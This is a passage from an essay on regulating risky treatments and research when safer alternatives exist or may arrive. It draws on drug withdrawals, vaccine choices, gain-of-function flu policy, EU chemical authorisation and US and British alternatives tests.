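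Neither analogy includes anyone like the neighbours. If the surgeon's operation had a 1% chance of releasing a gas that would kill people in the next ward, someone who made him wait for a safer method would have a serious defence. A patient has a strong claim to be saved, but that doesn't obviously entitle them to have strangers put in danger. Even if a ban harms patients, the ministry must still compare that harm with the harm the ban prevents.

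The conflict largely disappears when the same people face both dangers. Suppose an accident would kill 10,000 people chosen at random from the country that has the disease. Before anyone knows who will fall ill, the faster vaccine adds 0.9 in 100,000 to each citizen's risk of dying in an accident but removes a 2 in 100,000 risk of dying from the disease during the wait, so it lowers each citizen's overall risk of death. Only a citizen immune to the disease would have the same complaint as the neighbours.

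## What happened when safer drugs and vaccines were available or expected?

Drug regulators often have to decide whether to allow a treatment that works but sometimes kills, when a safer one has just appeared or may appear soon. They rarely know the probabilities as exactly as the health ministry in the vaccine example does. Their decisions still depend on what they compare the treatment with, as the history of the diabetes drug troglitazone illustrates.

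### Troglitazone and its replacements

Troglitazone, sold in the United States as Rezulin, is one of the glitazones, drugs that help the body respond to insulin. By 1997 doctors knew it could cause severe liver damage, and it left the British market that year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept it on sale, but had the manufacturer, Parke-Davis, strengthen the warnings several times and recommend close monitoring of patients' livers. In March 1999, an FDA advisory committee recommended keeping the drug for patients whose diabetes did not respond well to other drugs.

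According to *With demise of Rezulin, FDA suggests alternatives*, the agency had received 88 reports of liver failure possibly or probably related to Rezulin by 8 March 2000. Sixty-one patients had died and ten had needed a liver transplant. Such reports don't show the rate of harm, because nobody knows how many cases doctors failed to report.

By then the FDA had approved two other glitazones, rosiglitazone (Avandia) and pioglitazone (Actos). Parke-Davis withdrew troglitazone on 21 March 2000 at the agency's request. The FDA (2000) explained that the newer drugs offered the same benefits without the same risk. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug centre, said, "We are now confident that patients have safer alternatives".

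Troglitazone was no more toxic in 2000 than in 1999, but the alternatives had improved. In 1999, patients whom older drugs hadn't helped would have had high blood sugar without it, which can cause blindness, kidney failure and early death. A year later, they could instead take a drug that worked as well and did less damage to the liver. If a substitute gives the same benefit with no wait, the break-even risk is the substitute's own risk, and troglitazone's risk was higher.

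After the substitutes reached pharmacies, the FDA collected up to nine months of experience with them before acting, while some patients kept taking the more toxic drug. It wanted this experience because trials before approval are usually too small to reveal a rare liver injury. The substitutes also had unknown risks. *Rosiglitazone*, an article in the *BMJ*, reports that expert advisers noted a lack of good evidence for the drug when European regulators were considering it. In 2010, those regulators recommended suspending it. The FDA restricted its sale in the United States in 2011, then lifted the restrictions in 2013 after reviewing a trial that had not shown an increase in heart attacks. In 2000, the FDA could be fairly sure that rosiglitazone was safer for the liver, but much less sure that it was safer overall.

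Elliott (2000) pointed out in *FDA Removes Rezulin From the U.S. Market* that several European countries had already removed troglitazone, and that the FDA followed only once it had approved the alternatives. Patients doing well on older drugs lost little from the earlier European withdrawals, but patients for whom those drugs did not work, the group the FDA's committee had in mind, may have lost a good deal.

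### Placebo or existing treatment?

Before approval, a company can test a new drug against a placebo (an inactive treatment that looks the same) or an active comparator (a treatment doctors already use). A placebo trial compares the drug with the baseline, while an active-comparator trial compares it with an alternative, so the results can be very different. If 40% of patients improve on a placebo, 60% on the existing drug and 50% on the new one, the new drug's improvement rate is ten percentage points higher than the placebo's but ten points lower than the existing drug's.

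Companies have a practical reason to test new drugs against placebos rather than existing drugs, because larger differences can be detected with fewer patients. A trial needs about 95 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 60% at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% takes about 1,470 per group. To avoid such large trials, a company may run a non-inferiority trial, which tries to show only that its drug is not much worse than the existing one. The researchers choose the largest acceptable shortfall in advance. If they choose five percentage points, a slightly less effective drug can pass, which may be reasonable if it is also safer.

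Placebos have a scientific advantage too. If two drugs perform equally well in a trial without a placebo, the researchers may be unable to tell whether both worked or neither did. But patients with a serious disease may die if they get a placebo instead of a proven treatment. Researchers often avoid this by giving everyone the standard treatment and adding either the new drug or a placebo.

US law does not generally require a new drug to be better than existing ones. The drug must be effective, and its benefits must outweigh its risks. The alternatives enter as context for that judgment. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out the framework that reviewers now use, a table with these rows:

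- Analysis of Condition
- Current Treatment Options
- Benefit
- Risk and Risk Management

For each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions. Under Current Treatment Options, they consider how well approved treatments work, how safe they are and which patients they fail. They also consider non-drug treatments and drugs that doctors prescribe for unapproved uses. In a final section, they weigh the new drug's benefits and risks in light of all this.

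The framework contains no formula, but the FDA says it is likely to accept less risk of serious harm when many safer options exist or when the medicine is for healthy people. It may accept more risk, and more uncertainty, when patients with a serious disease have no other treatment. Even if a drug does more harm than good on average, the FDA can still approve it for a smaller group in which the balance is better. Troglitazone was in roughly this position after the 1999 committee meeting.

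When Congress required a framework of this kind in 2012, it kept the approval criteria the same. The FDA therefore asks whether a drug is better than the baseline, and accepts more or less risk depending on the alternatives. It lists only treatments already in use as alternatives, which leaves out a safer drug that might arrive in two years. This omission usually does little harm, because doctors can switch when the safer drug arrives and the FDA can ask for the older one to be withdrawn.

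### Two polio vaccines, two right answers

Two polio vaccines were available, one oral and one injected. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus, which in rare cases regains strength and paralyses the child who swallowed it or someone nearby. The injected vaccine contains killed virus and cannot cause polio. The United States had not had an outbreak of wild polio since 1979, but the oral vaccine caused about eight cases of paralysis a year there between 1980 and 1999. The country moved to a schedule combining the two vaccines in 1997 and to the injected vaccine alone in 2000.

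Countries where polio was still spreading kept the oral vaccine. It is given as drops in the mouth, so it requires no needle and little training, and each dose is much cheaper than an injected one. The live virus in it also multiplies in the gut and makes it harder for wild polio to grow there, so vaccinated children are less likely to infect others. The injected vaccine protects children well against paralysis but does less to stop them passing on the virus.

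In a hypothetical country, wild polio would paralyse 10,000 children a year without vaccination. The oral vaccine would prevent 80% of these cases but cause 50 itself, for a net 7,950 prevented. The injected vaccine, which is harder to deliver, would prevent 70%, or 7,000. Once wild polio is gone and unlikely to return, neither vaccine would have many cases left to prevent, but the oral one would still cause 50. The United States could therefore be right to choose the injected vaccine even if other countries are right to choose the oral one.

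The same reasoning explains why the United States did not switch earlier, although the killed vaccine had existed since 1955. While polio was circulating elsewhere in the Americas, travellers could bring it back, so the oral vaccine's ability to block its spread mattered more then. The Americas officially became free of wild polio in 1994.

In *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, Bhan and Green (2011) use India's continued reliance on the oral vaccine to illustrate two principles of public health ethics. A programme that imposes some risk must work in practice, and it must meet a necessity condition much like the one for self-defence. The oral vaccine meets both requirements in a country where injections would leave more children paralysed.

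However, the oral vaccine's risk extends beyond the countries that choose it. Where few children are immune, the weakened virus can spread from person to person and cause outbreaks, which in recent years have paralysed more people than wild polio. In 2022, a virus descended from the oral vaccine paralysed an unvaccinated man in New York State, more than 20 years after the United States stopped using that vaccine. Manufacturers have introduced an oral vaccine with a more stable virus, which is safer and keeps most of the older vaccine's advantages.

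### RotaShield in the United States

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea and infects nearly every child. In the late 1990s it killed 20 to 40 children a year in the United States, where most children could get prompt treatment for dehydration. The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, in August 1998, and about 600,000 children received it within nine months. Some then developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it.

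In the trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with one of 4,633 who received a placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first estimated one case for every 2,500 vaccinated children, according to MIT Technology Review, but about a year later the best estimate was one in 10,000. Wyeth, the manufacturer, suspended distribution in July 1999, and a CDC committee withdrew its recommendation of the vaccine that October.

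The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* later used information available in 1999 to estimate what would have happened each year with and without the vaccine.

| Per year in the United States | RotaShield kept | RotaShield withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from rotavirus | 9.8 | 30 |
| Deaths from the vaccine | 5.5 | 0 |
| Severe illnesses | 18,300 | 55,000 |

On these figures, keeping the vaccine would have halved deaths. The National Academies committee offered the case only as an illustration, and its ranges overlap, with 6.5 to 24 deaths a year with the vaccine and 20 to 40 without. It assumed that 75% of infants would receive the vaccine and that one in about 7,000 would develop intussusception because of it. Its estimates imply a break-even rate of about one in 1,900, which is higher than even the CDC's alarming first estimate.

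There were still reasons to withdraw the vaccine. Parents give vaccines to healthy children, and they can usually get a sick child to a hospital in time. A scare might also have put them off other vaccines. The moral argument about killing and failing to save gives each death caused a weight w relative to a death not prevented. RotaShield prevented about 3.7 deaths for each one it caused, so anyone who set w above 3.7 should have opposed it. But such a high weight is hard to defend here because the same infants were at risk from both the vaccine and the disease.

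The prospect of a safer vaccine was a weak reason on its own to stop using RotaShield. Doctors could have given RotaShield to each year's infants and switched when a better vaccine arrived, whereas the heart patient cannot undo her operation. The relevant comparison is therefore between using RotaShield until its successors arrived and using no vaccine in the meantime. Two successors, RotaTeq and Rotarix, came in 2006. At about 15 extra deaths a year, the seven-year gap led to the deaths of roughly 100 American children, assuming that vaccination would have reached 75% of infants from the start.

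But keeping RotaShield might have delayed its successors. In *The rotavirus story*, a report of a lecture by the rotavirus researcher Roger Glass, Smith (2017) notes that the first vaccine's failure left the market open to new manufacturers. Researchers would also have found it harder to justify placebo trials if every American infant was supposed to receive RotaShield.

The successors needed trials of more than 60,000 infants each to look for intussusception, the rare side effect that the RotaShield trials had been too small to confirm. Neither trial found an increased risk. Glass, Tate and colleagues (2021), in *The Rotavirus Vaccine Story*, report that later monitoring in high- and middle-income countries found between one and six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants. The successors were therefore safer than RotaShield but still carried some risk of intussusception.

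A different schedule might have made RotaShield itself safer, though the evidence for this came after 1999. *Group A rotavirus gastroenteritis* cites studies that linked the danger to giving the first dose at 90 days or older, when infants are naturally more prone to intussusception. Researchers later tested the vaccine again in Ghana and South Africa on a modified schedule.

### Should poor countries have had RotaShield?

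Rotavirus killed about 500,000 children a year in Africa and Asia. The bioethicist Charles Weijer calculated that RotaShield would at worst have caused 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year in developing countries, according to VAX Report's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus*. A figure of that size would result, for example, if 100 million infants received the vaccine, one in 10,000 developed intussusception and a quarter of those died because they couldn't get surgery.

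Bhan and Green accept that withdrawing RotaShield was prudent in the United States, but they argue that the failure to test and use it in poor countries may have led to millions of deaths. The table shows what would have to be true for that claim to hold over the ten years from the withdrawal to 2009, when the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended rotavirus vaccination worldwide. It assumes 500,000 rotavirus deaths a year without a vaccine, 50% protection, and Weijer's worst case for side effects.

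| Average share of children vaccinated over ten years | Rotavirus deaths prevented | Deaths caused by the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| 35% | 875,000 | 8,750 |
| 70% | 1,750,000 | 17,500 |
| 100% | 2,500,000 | 25,000 |

Waiting is more likely to have led to hundreds of thousands of deaths than millions, because preventing millions would have required nearly every child to receive the vaccine from the beginning. Real programmes start slowly. No low-income country had adopted either successor by July 2011, five years after the first US approval, and by about 2020 rotavirus vaccines were available to only 54% of the world's children. In every row, the vaccine prevents 100 deaths for each one it causes, so there is still a case for using it even if w is very high.

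This estimate depends on how well RotaShield would have worked in places where nobody had tested it. Glass and colleagues report that its successors prevented 85% to 95% of severe cases in their first large trials, but only 50% to 64% in Africa and Asia. Even at 10% protection, RotaShield would have prevented 20 deaths for each one it caused.

Opponents of using the vaccine abroad could point to the missing trials, the shortage of surgeons and the unfairness of giving poor children a product that rich countries had rejected. Weijer answered the charge of unfairness by calling it "imperialistic" to impose the American standard on a country where one child in 200 dies of rotavirus. Supporters called for cost-effectiveness studies and a trial in a country with high mortality, in letters published as *Future of research into rotavirus vaccine* (Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata, 2001) and a companion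 piece by the Venezuelan researcher Irene Pérez-Schael. Pérez-Schael objected that politicians treated inaction as if it had no consequences. She also thought intussusception might be rarer in developing countries.

Glass tried to persuade the Indian authorities to test the vaccine. According to Smith, they understood the numerical argument but thought it politically impossible to test a product that the United States had withdrawn. Wyeth also stopped making it. American officials had based their decision on American death rates, but it in effect made the vaccine unavailable everywhere. *The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* describes these international consequences as foreseen but unintended.

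Later decisions gave more weight to deaths from rotavirus. The WHO had set strict age limits for the newer vaccines to reduce the risk of intussusception, which excluded many children who came to clinics late. Hallowell and colleagues cite a model in which dropping the limits in developing countries would prevent another 47,200 rotavirus deaths a year and might cause 294 deaths from intussusception. The WHO revised its advice.

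### Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines

Developing a replacement was the slow part with RotaShield, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic some researchers worried more about the time needed to test vaccines. An ordinary efficacy trial gives thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and waits for some of them to catch the disease. In March 2020, Nir Eyal, Marc Lipsitch and Peter Smith proposed human challenge trials instead, which they thought could save many months. Researchers would give small groups of healthy young adults a vaccine or a placebo, then deliberately expose them all to the virus.

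Volunteers in a COVID-19 challenge trial would have faced most of the added risk, and they would have consented to it. In 2020, the virus killed roughly one in 10,000 infected people in their mid-twenties. If 100 unprotected volunteers of that age had caught it, the chance that one of them died would have been about 1%. By January 2021, governments were reporting more than 10,000 COVID-19 deaths a day. If a challenge trial had brought mass vaccination forward by even a few days, the expected benefit would have been far larger than the risk to the volunteers.

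Critics replied that doctors had no proven treatment in early 2020 and knew little about the lasting effects of infection. A vaccine that protected healthy 25-year-olds might fail in 80-year-olds. A trial with a few hundred volunteers cannot reveal rare side effects, and even the much larger RotaShield trial had failed to reveal one, so regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people.

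Ordinary trials were faster than many people had feared because the virus was spreading widely. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main trial, which enrolled more than 43,000 people, on 27 July 2020 and announced the first efficacy results on 9 November. In the final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group had caught COVID-19, compared with eight in the vaccine group. The United Kingdom authorised the vaccine on 2 December.

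The first COVID-19 challenge study began in London in March 2021, three months after the first vaccines were approved, so it did not speed up their approval. The researchers wanted to find a dose of virus that would reliably infect people, and they did not test a vaccine. They exposed 36 volunteers aged 18 to 29 to the virus. About half became infected, and none became seriously ill.

A challenge trial that was ready in July 2020 could have shortened the 15-week wait for efficacy results. The saving would have been smaller in the United States, where the FDA wanted about two months of safety data on at least half of the participants. But researchers would have had to start preparing the trial earlier, because they first had to manufacture a suitable virus, find the right dose and obtain ethical approval. Governments could do more of that work before the next pandemic, when preparing a trial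 does not yet commit anyone to infecting volunteers.

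## What happens when a rule demands proof that no safer route exists?

US drug law lets a company sell a new drug even if a safer one is already on the market. Some other rules are stricter and allow a dangerous activity only if nobody could get the same result more safely. These rules turn the moral necessity condition into a legal test, so someone has to decide what counts as the same result. Scientists have argued over that question for more than a decade in debates about research that makes dangerous viruses more transmissible.

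### Making bird flu more contagious

In late 2011, word leaked that two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. H5N1 had killed roughly 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. Flu passes between ferrets in much the same way as between people, so the new viruses might have been able to cause a pandemic. People often call such work gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology.

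Fouchier, Kawaoka and their colleagues defended the experiments but agreed in January 2012 to stop them for 60 days. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause to about a year, then declared it over.

The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani (2014) argued in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that the experiments were unethical. They based their case on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that American judges set out after trying Nazi doctors. Under the Code, an experiment's risk must not exceed its humanitarian importance, and its results must be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". The Code protects people who take part in experiments, but Lipsitch and Galvani argued that its principles apply even more strongly when an experiment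 endangers the public.

There are safer ways to study how flu adapts to people. Researchers can model viral proteins on a computer, test single proteins instead of whole viruses, compare the genes of bird and human strains, or work with seasonal flu, to which people already have some immunity. Work on universal flu vaccines, new antiviral drugs and faster vaccine manufacture could also protect people, without explaining how flu becomes transmissible.

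### How likely is an accident?

Lipsitch and Galvani used US records to estimate about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years would have an 18% chance of at least one infection. They cite an estimate that at least one in ten flu infections would lead to extensive spread, which gives the ten-year programme about a 2% chance of starting a large outbreak.

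Fouchier rejected this estimate in a statement reported in CIDRAP's *Experts call for alternatives to 'gain-of-function' flu studies*. He said that the records covered only 11 infections in seven years, and that none involved a virus, killed anyone or spread to a second person. He added that research had never triggered a viral pandemic.

Lipsitch and Galvani, in *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments*, replied that an enhanced flu virus would probably be more contagious than the bacteria in those records. They also cited the H1N1 flu, absent since the 1950s, whose return in 1977 they attributed to a laboratory accident. Fouchier accepts that a mistake brought the virus back but calls the laboratory explanation speculation. He suggests the virus could have come from a vaccine test. If so, the pandemic still began with medical research.

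Later estimates were even further apart. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, reports that Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, with 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths if one occurred. Fouchier started with the same data but allowed for his laboratory's special precautions, and concluded that an accident would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. The two estimates of annual risk differ by a factor of at least three million.

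A report by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific gave an estimate much closer to Lipsitch's. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the consultancy estimated that accidents across all US research of this kind had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. It also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents.

If Fouchier's figure is right, safer methods would reduce the risk very little, so it hardly matters whether they exist. Few people outside the field would rely on his figure, because it depends on the precautions working almost perfectly. At Gryphon's upper estimate, the risk of a pandemic that kills 2 million people adds 2,000 expected deaths a year, so the quality of the alternatives matters a great deal.

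### The same question or the same benefit?

When Lipsitch and Galvani wrote, the US Department of Health and Human Services funded these H5N1 experiments only if there were "no feasible alternative methods to address the same scientific question" at less risk. They proposed a broader test, with the experiments acceptable only if safer methods could not achieve the same public health benefit.

Fouchier and Kawaoka replied mainly on the narrower ground. Fouchier said the alternatives were important and already under way, but that only experiments with infectious viruses could show conclusively how flu adapts to mammals. Kawaoka warned that seasonal flu behaves differently from H5N1, so results from it could be misleading. Lipsitch and Galvani had already conceded that a full understanding would eventually require work with intact viruses. In their rejoinder, they also accepted that the alternatives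 might not answer exactly the same question. But they argued that understanding transmissibility is not an end in itself when the experiments put lives at risk, and that researchers would need to be confident their work would prevent more deaths than it caused.

The two sides also disagreed about how many lives the experiments could save. Kawaoka said the experiments had shown that H5N1 could cause a pandemic, which supported stockpiling vaccines, and that they could help governments choose which strains to prepare for. Lipsitch and Galvani replied that the United States had already stockpiled tens of millions of doses. They also doubted that a list of dangerous mutations would help much, because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes. When other researchers put mutations from the ferret experiments into a newer bird strain, the expected effect disappeared.

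Even warnings from a reliable list of mutations might come too late. Most of the H5N1 gene sequences submitted to a major public database between 2008 and 2013 were over eight months old when they appeared there. China also kept most of its live bird markets open after H7N9, another bird flu, showed much stronger warning signs than such a list could give.

Kawaoka has a partial answer on stockpiles. Vaccines expire, so governments have to keep deciding whether to replace them, and some experts had argued that H5N1 would never cause a pandemic. Proof that it could might stop a government from letting its stockpile lapse. The experiments then deserve credit for making a lapse less likely, a much smaller benefit than the stockpile itself.

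The wording of the test matters. Suppose a ten-year programme has a 1.8% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 2 million people, which adds 36,000 expected deaths. Its findings would save 100,000 lives if nobody did any other flu research, but safer research would save 80,000 of those same people. The risky programme then saves only 20,000 more lives, fewer than the 36,000 deaths it is expected to cause. It therefore fails when compared with the safer research, even though it could pass a test that required only proof that no safer method can answer its exact scientific question.

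If safer research would save only half of those people, the risky programme would save 50,000 more and be worth doing. Its supporters therefore need to show that answering their question would save many people whom other research would miss, not just that the question is unique.

A broad purpose can also be unfair. If the purpose is to save lives, a virologist would have to show that her study does more good than buying mosquito nets, and very little research would pass. At the other extreme, if the purpose of an experiment is to find out what happens in that experiment, nothing else can achieve it. Reducing deaths from flu is a sensible middle course because supporters of the experiments cite that benefit themselves.

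### From an alternatives test to a ban

The US government paused funding for some of these experiments in October 2014. HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) later set the conditions for funding work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, meaning microbes that researchers have made more transmissible or virulent and that could cause a pandemic. One condition was that no feasible, equally efficacious method could address the same question with less risk. The words "equally efficacious" favour the faster route, because a method that answers nine tenths of the question doesn't count as an alternative, however much safer it is.

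HHS has described three projects it reviewed under the framework. The first two had received money for other research during the pause. HHS reviewers considered them in 2018, recommended changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits, and found that no equally effective alternative existed. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) then released the money for both projects.

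In the third case, HHS reviewers accepted part of the proposed work with extra precautions, but NIAID, the funder, moved the whole award to approaches that did not involve enhanced pathogens. It evidently thought that safer work was a better use of the money. This is the only one of the three projects in which a safer route replaced the proposed work, and the funder made that choice.

The White House issued a broader policy in May 2024 that would still have had reviewers consider less risky methods. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and called for a new policy within 120 days, but the new policy took more than 14 months.

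The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or more resistant to treatment. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, the virologist Wain-Hobson reads this as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, which he has long opposed. If a project might produce one of the outcomes, an independent board must check that it falls outside the ban, and the researchers must submit a plan for keeping it outside, including any changes to their experiments. Researchers may still do purely computational work, one of the safer methods that Lipsitch and Galvani recommended, as long as it doesn't involve a foreign organisation or person of concern.

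The new policy has no test of alternatives, so a banned project loses its funding whether or not a safer method exists. Officials justify the ban by saying that the potential benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, which compares the research with the baseline. The ban sacrifices little if Lipsitch and Galvani are right about the alternatives. But if Fouchier is right that only experiments with infectious viruses can answer some questions, the public will have to do without those answers or rely on researchers in other countries.

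The boundary of the ban is also unclear. Under a footnote, officials should weigh a project's contribution to vaccines and other medical products against the harm it could do, so the benefits can affect what counts as dangerous. Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. The article adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other specialists say the limits could leave the country less prepared for new outbreaks.

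Funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions. According to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes, projects that the National Institutes of Health had identified as potentially dangerous were still paused in late November, pending the agency's own requirements. By then the suspension had lasted about 18 months. A project that the board eventually approves will have lost that time without becoming any safer.

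### Lead pigments in the European Union

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, applies an alternatives test to some of the most hazardous substances in industrial use. If a company can't show that it adequately controls the risk of such a substance, Article 60(4) allows the use only if the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative substance or technology. Benefits that outweigh the risk are therefore not enough if a suitable alternative exists. An alternative is suitable if switching to it would reduce the overall risk and if it is technically and economically feasible.

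In 2016, the European Commission authorised DCC Maastricht to sell two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, for uses such as industrial paint and road markings. Sweden challenged the decision in court, arguing that suitable substitutes were already on the market.

The EU's General Court annulled the authorisation in *Sweden v Commission* (2019). The Commission had allowed the pigments only where nothing else could provide the performance a customer needed, and it had asked for more information about those needs. The judges took this as a sign that the Commission had not finished checking for alternatives before granting the authorisation. They held that the company had to show that no alternatives were available, and that the Commission should refuse if more than negligible doubt remained. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2021 but kept the authorisation in force until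 the Commission made a new decision, so the pigments could still be sold in the meantime.

It is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, and a strict burden of proof will sometimes block a use that has no real substitute. Whether that is worth it depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose a wrong refusal would cost industry £10 million, and a wrong approval would cause £30 million of avoidable illness. If π is the chance that a suitable alternative exists, refusing is better when

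30π > 10(1 − π), which is the same as π > 25%

A regulator would be too lenient here if it refused only when an alternative was more likely than not to exist, and too strict if it refused whenever there was a 5% chance of one. The General Court's standard makes sense if a wrong approval is many times worse than a wrong refusal, or if companies would otherwise have little reason to look for substitutes.

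REACH makes alternatives easier to find by inviting outsiders to submit information about them. A rival that sells a safer pigment has a strong incentive to do so, although it may exaggerate how well its product works. Virus research rarely has such competitors. The people who know the field best are often those who want to do the experiments, which is why Lipsitch and Galvani wanted an assessment that those experts did not dominate.

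The law also allows for cases where an alternative works in general but not yet for a particular company. That company can still receive an authorisation if it submits a plan and timetable for switching. Authorisations come up for review after a set period, so a company can't keep one forever just because no substitute existed when it applied.

### Looking at alternatives without having to choose them

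The National Environmental Policy Act, a US law from 1969, requires federal agencies to study alternatives to major projects but lets them reject the least harmful one. An agency can publish a report showing that another route would destroy less wetland and then approve the original route. The requirement may still change decisions, because officials have to explain their choice in public and opponents can use the report against them.

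An agency's description of a project's purpose largely determines which alternatives it has to study. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), residents objected to expanding an airport in Toledo, Ohio, for an air cargo company. Aviation officials had examined only two options in detail, approving the expansion or not approving it. The court accepted this because the officials' aim was to help Toledo establish a cargo hub, and an airport in another city could not do that.

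A court reached the opposite result in *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). The city of Marion, Illinois, wanted to build a dam and reservoir to supply itself and a neighbouring water district. The Corps considered only single sources that could supply both. The court held that the real purpose was to supply water to both users, and that the Corps should have considered two separate sources. The two cases are hard to reconcile completely, but in *Simmons* the Corps had defined the problem so that only a single source could solve it.

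In 2023, Congress amended the law to require agencies to study a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible and meet the proposal's purpose and need. When agencies consider taking no action, they must include any environmental damage that would result. This corrects a bias against new projects. For example, an agency reviewing a proposed wind farm has to count the pollution from the power stations that would keep running without it. But the amendment also confirms that agencies can leave out options that don't fit the stated purpose.

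The Supreme Court then told courts, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), to defer to agencies on the scope and detail of environmental reports, as long as the agencies' choices are reasonable. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had faulted the government's report, which ran to more than 3,600 pages, for not fully studying the additional drilling and refining that the railway would lead to. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. The dispute was about which effects to study, but judges will probably also defer to agencies on which alternatives to study. That would make it harder for opponents to win by arguing that a report leaves out a safer route.

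American rules on filling wetlands are stricter. They forbid a permit if a practicable alternative would do less damage to the aquatic environment. For a project that doesn't need to be near water, such as a shopping centre, officials presume that an alternative site exists unless the developer clearly shows otherwise. This gives the developer a reason to look for another site before applying.

### Britain's test of gross disproportion

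British safety law deals more directly with how burdensome a safer option can be before it is no longer required. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the widow of a miner sued after the side of an underground road collapsed and killed him. The mine's owners argued that supporting every such road would be too expensive. Lord Justice Asquith held that owners must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". They could leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The owners had not shown this for the road where the miner died, so they lost.

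The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 extended the same approach to employers generally. They must protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, and a prosecuted employer has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. Separate rules on hazardous substances apply this standard to substitution, so a factory should replace a toxic solvent with a safer one when that is reasonably practicable.

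The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the Act, gives the example of a chemical plant with a one in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure many more. Over the plant's remaining 25 years, the expected harm comes to about £9,300, which is the most that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support spending to eliminate the risk. The Executive suggests that the company might have to spend up to ten times as much, or £93,000, before the cost became grossly disproportionate. It has no fixed formula for the multiplier, which tends to be larger when the possible harm is greater.

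If k is the multiplier, the safer option is compulsory unless its extra cost is more than k times the harm it prevents. This rule allows for degrees, whereas under the REACH test regulators must declare a substitute either suitable or unsuitable. A substitute is compulsory if it costs slightly more and is much safer, but not if it costs far more and is barely safer.

The multiplier causes trouble when the safer option also loses lives. In the original vaccine example, waiting for the second vaccine avoids 900 expected deaths. If that vaccine took 12 years to arrive instead of two, waiting would lose 1,200 lives. A ministry that applied a multiplier of three would still have to wait, because 1,200 is less than three times 900, even though waiting would be expected to lose 300 more lives than it saved. Requiring the ministry to wait is easiest to defend if an accident would kill people who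 gain nothing from the vaccine.

### Purpose, proof and delay

The table compares how the rules settle the points on which most cases depend.

| Rule | Who defines the purpose | Who has to prove what | How much worse the safer route may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| US virus research, 2017 | Researchers, through the question they propose to study | Reviewers must find that no safer method exists | It must be equally effective |
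| US virus research, 2026 | The purpose doesn't affect whether the research needs a safer method | Researchers must show that their work is outside the ban | There is no limit |
| REACH | The company, through the use it applies for | The company must show that no suitable alternative exists | It must be technically and economically feasible |
| US environmental review | The agency, often guided by the developer | Opponents must show that the agency was unreasonable | It must be feasible, but the agency can still reject it |
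| British safety law | The employer, through the work it does | The employer must show that doing more was not reasonably practicable | The extra cost can be high but not grossly disproportionate |

An applicant who defines the product's purpose can often win approval before anyone discusses safety. A paint company can describe its product as a yellow that stays bright for 15 years outdoors, which rules out a lead-free yellow that lasts 12. Regulators can test such a description by asking what customers would do if the product disappeared. If most would repaint a little sooner, the longer life is a convenience, and the company should count the earlier repainting as part of the substitute's extra cost.

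Delay gets less attention than money in these rules. British law counts time as part of the sacrifice, but a REACH applicant mostly has to assess substitutes that already exist or that it could adopt on a realistic timetable. A regulator can approve a pigment for a few years and review the decision when a better one is ready. This works because the harm from a pigment builds up gradually, so ending its use prevents further harm.

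A temporary licence helps much less against a single catastrophe. The dangerous vaccine in the original example would cause its accident within weeks, so a ministry that approved it for two years would already have taken the whole risk by the time the safer vaccine arrived. A laboratory that enhances viruses can stop its experiments when its licence expires, but it can't take back published results, which less careful laboratories can use. If a safer route is two years away, a regulator has to compare it with the faster one before granting the first licence.

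## What was nuclear power compared with?

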